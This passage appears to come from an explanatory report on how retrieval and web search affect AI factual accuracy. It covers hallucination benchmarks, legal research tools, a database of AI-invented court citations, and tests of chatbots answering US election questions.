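Running code helps with ordinary multi-step problems in a similar way. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on networks of 10 to 10,000 nodes, with tasks such as finding the shortest route. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned in text, its score fell from 31.7% on the smallest networks to 0.5% on the largest. Models that can write and run code solve many of the classic problems almost perfectly, because software libraries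 carry out the steps. The model still has to recognise the problem and choose the right method, which gets harder when a question combines several tasks. Going from one task to four lowered scores by about 20 points on average.

A model can contribute to a major proof and still lose track of four swaps when it has to answer immediately. The proof shows what the model can do with written steps, tools and many attempts, but very little about its unwritten reasoning. Lean's checker also confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If a model or a person mistranslates the original problem, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

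## Retrieval, web search and the record of systems in use

A proof checker can reject a wrong step in mathematics, but most everyday questions have no such checker, so developers often let the model look things up instead. The system still has to find the right document, and the model has to read it correctly.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a voter asks an assistant, "When do I have to register to vote?", and their state requires registration at least 15 days before the election on November 3, 2026. The deadline is October 19. The assistant could make an error in finding the state's rule, finding the election date or calculating the deadline.

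| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model writes search terms | It leaves out the state or the year |
| Search | A search engine or database looks for matching pages | Its index lacks the state's current page |
| Selection | Software ranks the results and gives the model a few passages | The 2024 page ranks above the 2026 page |
| Reading | The model looks for the relevant passage | It picks the deadline for requesting a mail ballot |
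| Answer | The model works out the date and writes a reply | It miscounts and writes October 18 |
| Citation | The model links the date to a source | The linked page doesn't mention the deadline |

Retrieval systems can have trouble selecting the right passage. Many turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank the passages by the dot product q · d, which is larger when the meanings are similar. Pages about the 2024 and 2026 voting deadlines use nearly the same words, so their scores may be almost equal. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a source from the wrong year or state can make a voter miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

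The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes an early 2025 citation test. Researchers gave eight AI search products 200 news articles from 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article and credit its source. The products were wrong on more than 60% of 1,600 queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% of its answers wrong, and ChatGPT Search was completely wrong on 57%. The products had to search as well as cite, so some of the wrong citations may have come from failed searches.

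### Missing documents and misread documents

To improve a system like this, developers need to know whether it failed to find the answer or found it and misread it. If s is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, then:

error rate = (1 − s) × e_missing + s × e_present

Here e_missing is the error rate when the text lacks the answer, and e_present is the error rate when the text contains it.

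Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 1,000 questions and retrieves a document containing the answer for 850 of them. It misreads the document 6% of the time, which produces 51 errors. On the other 150 questions, it gives a wrong answer half the time, which produces 75 more errors, and otherwise abstains or answers correctly from what it learned in training. The total is 126 errors, or 12.6%, and most of them come from the questions where retrieval failed.

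Halving the number of missing documents would reduce the total to about 93 errors. With the same search, training the model to abstain more often, so that it gives wrong answers to only 10% of the questions with missing documents, would reduce the total to 66. Perfect search would still leave 60 errors, so in this example learning when to abstain helps almost as much as never missing a document.

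*Sufficient Context* (2024) applies this split to real systems. One language model classifies whether the text retrieved for each question is enough to infer the answer. Another labels the system's reply as a correct answer, an abstention or a hallucination.

The larger models in the study, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models made many errors even with sufficient text.

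Adding text can also make a model abstain less. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. Part of the increase may be because searches tend to fail on harder questions. A document on the right subject may also make a name seem familiar, and familiarity suppresses refusals in some models, but this explanation is only a guess.

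Insufficient text can still help, since it may supply one fact and the model's training another. Discarding every insufficient document would therefore lose some correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2–10%.

### Conversations with citations

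*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers, where a model has to support many claims. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about court cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model, playing the user, asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims on every subject except programming.

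The judging software takes up to five random claims from each reply, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In an example on *HalluHard*'s website, a reply includes the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced the test. The paper is real, but according to it, the test's answers should not change over time.

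For programming, the judge looks for invented installation steps, imports and function calls, and one is enough to fail the whole reply.

The table gives hallucination rates without and with web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
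| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Accounts of the study disagree about whether search helped the newest models it tested. The paper's figures show that search cut the average hallucination rate by about half for Opus and by somewhat less than a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two of the eight results, but the increases are small enough to be chance, since each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims, or 600 replies for programming. The website gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which fits Opus but is too low for GPT-5.2.

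A true claim still fails if its source doesn't support it, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that three claims in ten were false. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Even with search, the cited source didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's.

Part of this problem came from the search tools. The models couldn't open PDF files from the search results, and many papers are available mainly in that form. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus more encyclopedias, which probably explains much of the difference between them. A tool that opens PDFs might therefore reduce these errors without changing the model's weights.

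On the subjects that required citations, models also hallucinated more in later rounds. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later, apparently because the models relied on their own earlier text. In programming, models hallucinated less in later rounds, probably because the follow-up requests were narrower.

Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. The models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. This fits the evidence that a partly familiar name can keep a model from refusing to answer. For the same reason, a model that decides when to search could skip the search on questions where it needs one.

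Error rates are much lower on easier material. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models on long factual answers with browsing and found hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7%. Without browsing, those five and two other models had rates of 0.8% to 37.7%. *HalluHard*'s figures apply better to detailed research questions than to ordinary use.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers began marketing retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations in 2023. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations. In a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products from the two companies. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the same range from the study's 2025 journal version.

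The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. In one case, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real decision that a legal database should contain, so the tool needed to identify it as overruled.

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this product wasn't designed for researching case law, and then gave the team access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. In the expanded test, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three products, 33%. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said its own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination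 rate.

The companies' and researchers' figures may both be accurate, because some of the researchers' questions contained false premises that customers may rarely include. LexisNexis had also promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. A link can guarantee that a case exists, but a lawyer also needs to know whether the case supports the argument. The study covers the 2024 products, so its percentages may not apply to current versions.

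### Invented citations in court

Courts are ruling on a growing number of filings that contain AI-invented material, usually fake citations that nobody checked. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of these decisions. It contained about 712 in December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A copy from April 2026 lists 1,352. By October 10 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill.

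The total roughly tripled in less than ten months, but this doesn't mean that models became three times as likely to invent a case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a filing only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer removed before filing. It also doesn't count AI-assisted filings in which every citation was correct.

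Without that last number, we can't calculate an error rate. The 2,000 cases would be 2% of filings made with AI if lawyers had used it in 100,000 filings, but 0.02% if they had used it in 10 million. If courts had caught only one bad filing in ten, the true rates would be ten times higher, at 20% and 0.2%.

The database's count can rise because more lawyers use AI, because opponents and judges check more citations, or because courts catch up with old filings. It can therefore keep rising even though the newest models rarely invent references in tests, and lawyers may also use older or cheaper models. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that the problem persists despite court orders and professional training on AI. The database is good evidence that these errors reach real cases and that people fail to catch them, but not a way to rank models.

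The decisions may also create a new problem for retrieval. When a judge quotes an invented case, its name appears in a genuine legal document, where a search tool may find it. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases mark such citations.

### Chatbots and voting rules

A test with a fixed set of questions supplies the missing denominator. In the fall of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on common questions about 63 US election races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. Some products did noticeably better in one language than the other when asked the same kinds of questions in English and Spanish.

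In October, 13.9% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, about 7% of the other four's answers were wrong or outdated.

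In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

In McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the original NPR report, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

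Anthropic's objection matters because a product can add web search and instructions to its underlying model, so a test through the developer interface may measure a different system from the one voters use. The nonprofit also checked the website, which largely resolves the objection if it asked enough of the same questions there.

States publish their deadlines, so the errors probably don't come from a lack of public information. But the overall results don't show whether a system failed to search, chose an old page or misread the right one. To separate these causes, researchers would need to save the passages each system retrieved and check whether they contained the answer, as in the sufficient-context study.

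Other tests gave higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers in a new study were incomplete or outdated. In May, the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests used different questions, and an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong, so these three figures don't show that chatbots improved between May and October.

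### Errors that remain when search works

Retrieval can largely fix ignorance of a recent or obscure fact, as long as a reliable document exists and the system finds it. It can also help a model combine facts, since some models that often fail to combine two facts from memory combine them reliably when both are in the prompt.

Answering a question that depends on two facts can take more than one search. A page about Hamlet may mention Denmark but not Copenhagen, so a system that searches only for "capital of Hamlet's country" could miss the second fact. A system that reads the first page and then searches for "capital of Denmark" has written down the intermediate answer and used it in the next step. This is a form of written reasoning, and an error in the first search can lead the system to search for the capital of the wrong country.

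More documents can also make the answer harder to find. If a search returns both the 2024 and 2026 deadlines, the model has to choose the current one, much as it does when a variable changes value several times in a conversation. Web pages add a difficulty because they may reach the model in any order and without clear dates. Removing outdated pages before the model reads them would help, but the software would first have to identify them.

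Even with the right page in the prompt, a model may add a claim that the page doesn't support, and grading that gives no credit for abstaining encourages this. Developers can have a second program compare each claim with its cited passage before the user sees the answer. Checking a claim is easier than writing the answer because the claim and the evidence are both available. The check works only if the program can open the full source, and it can't detect errors in the source.
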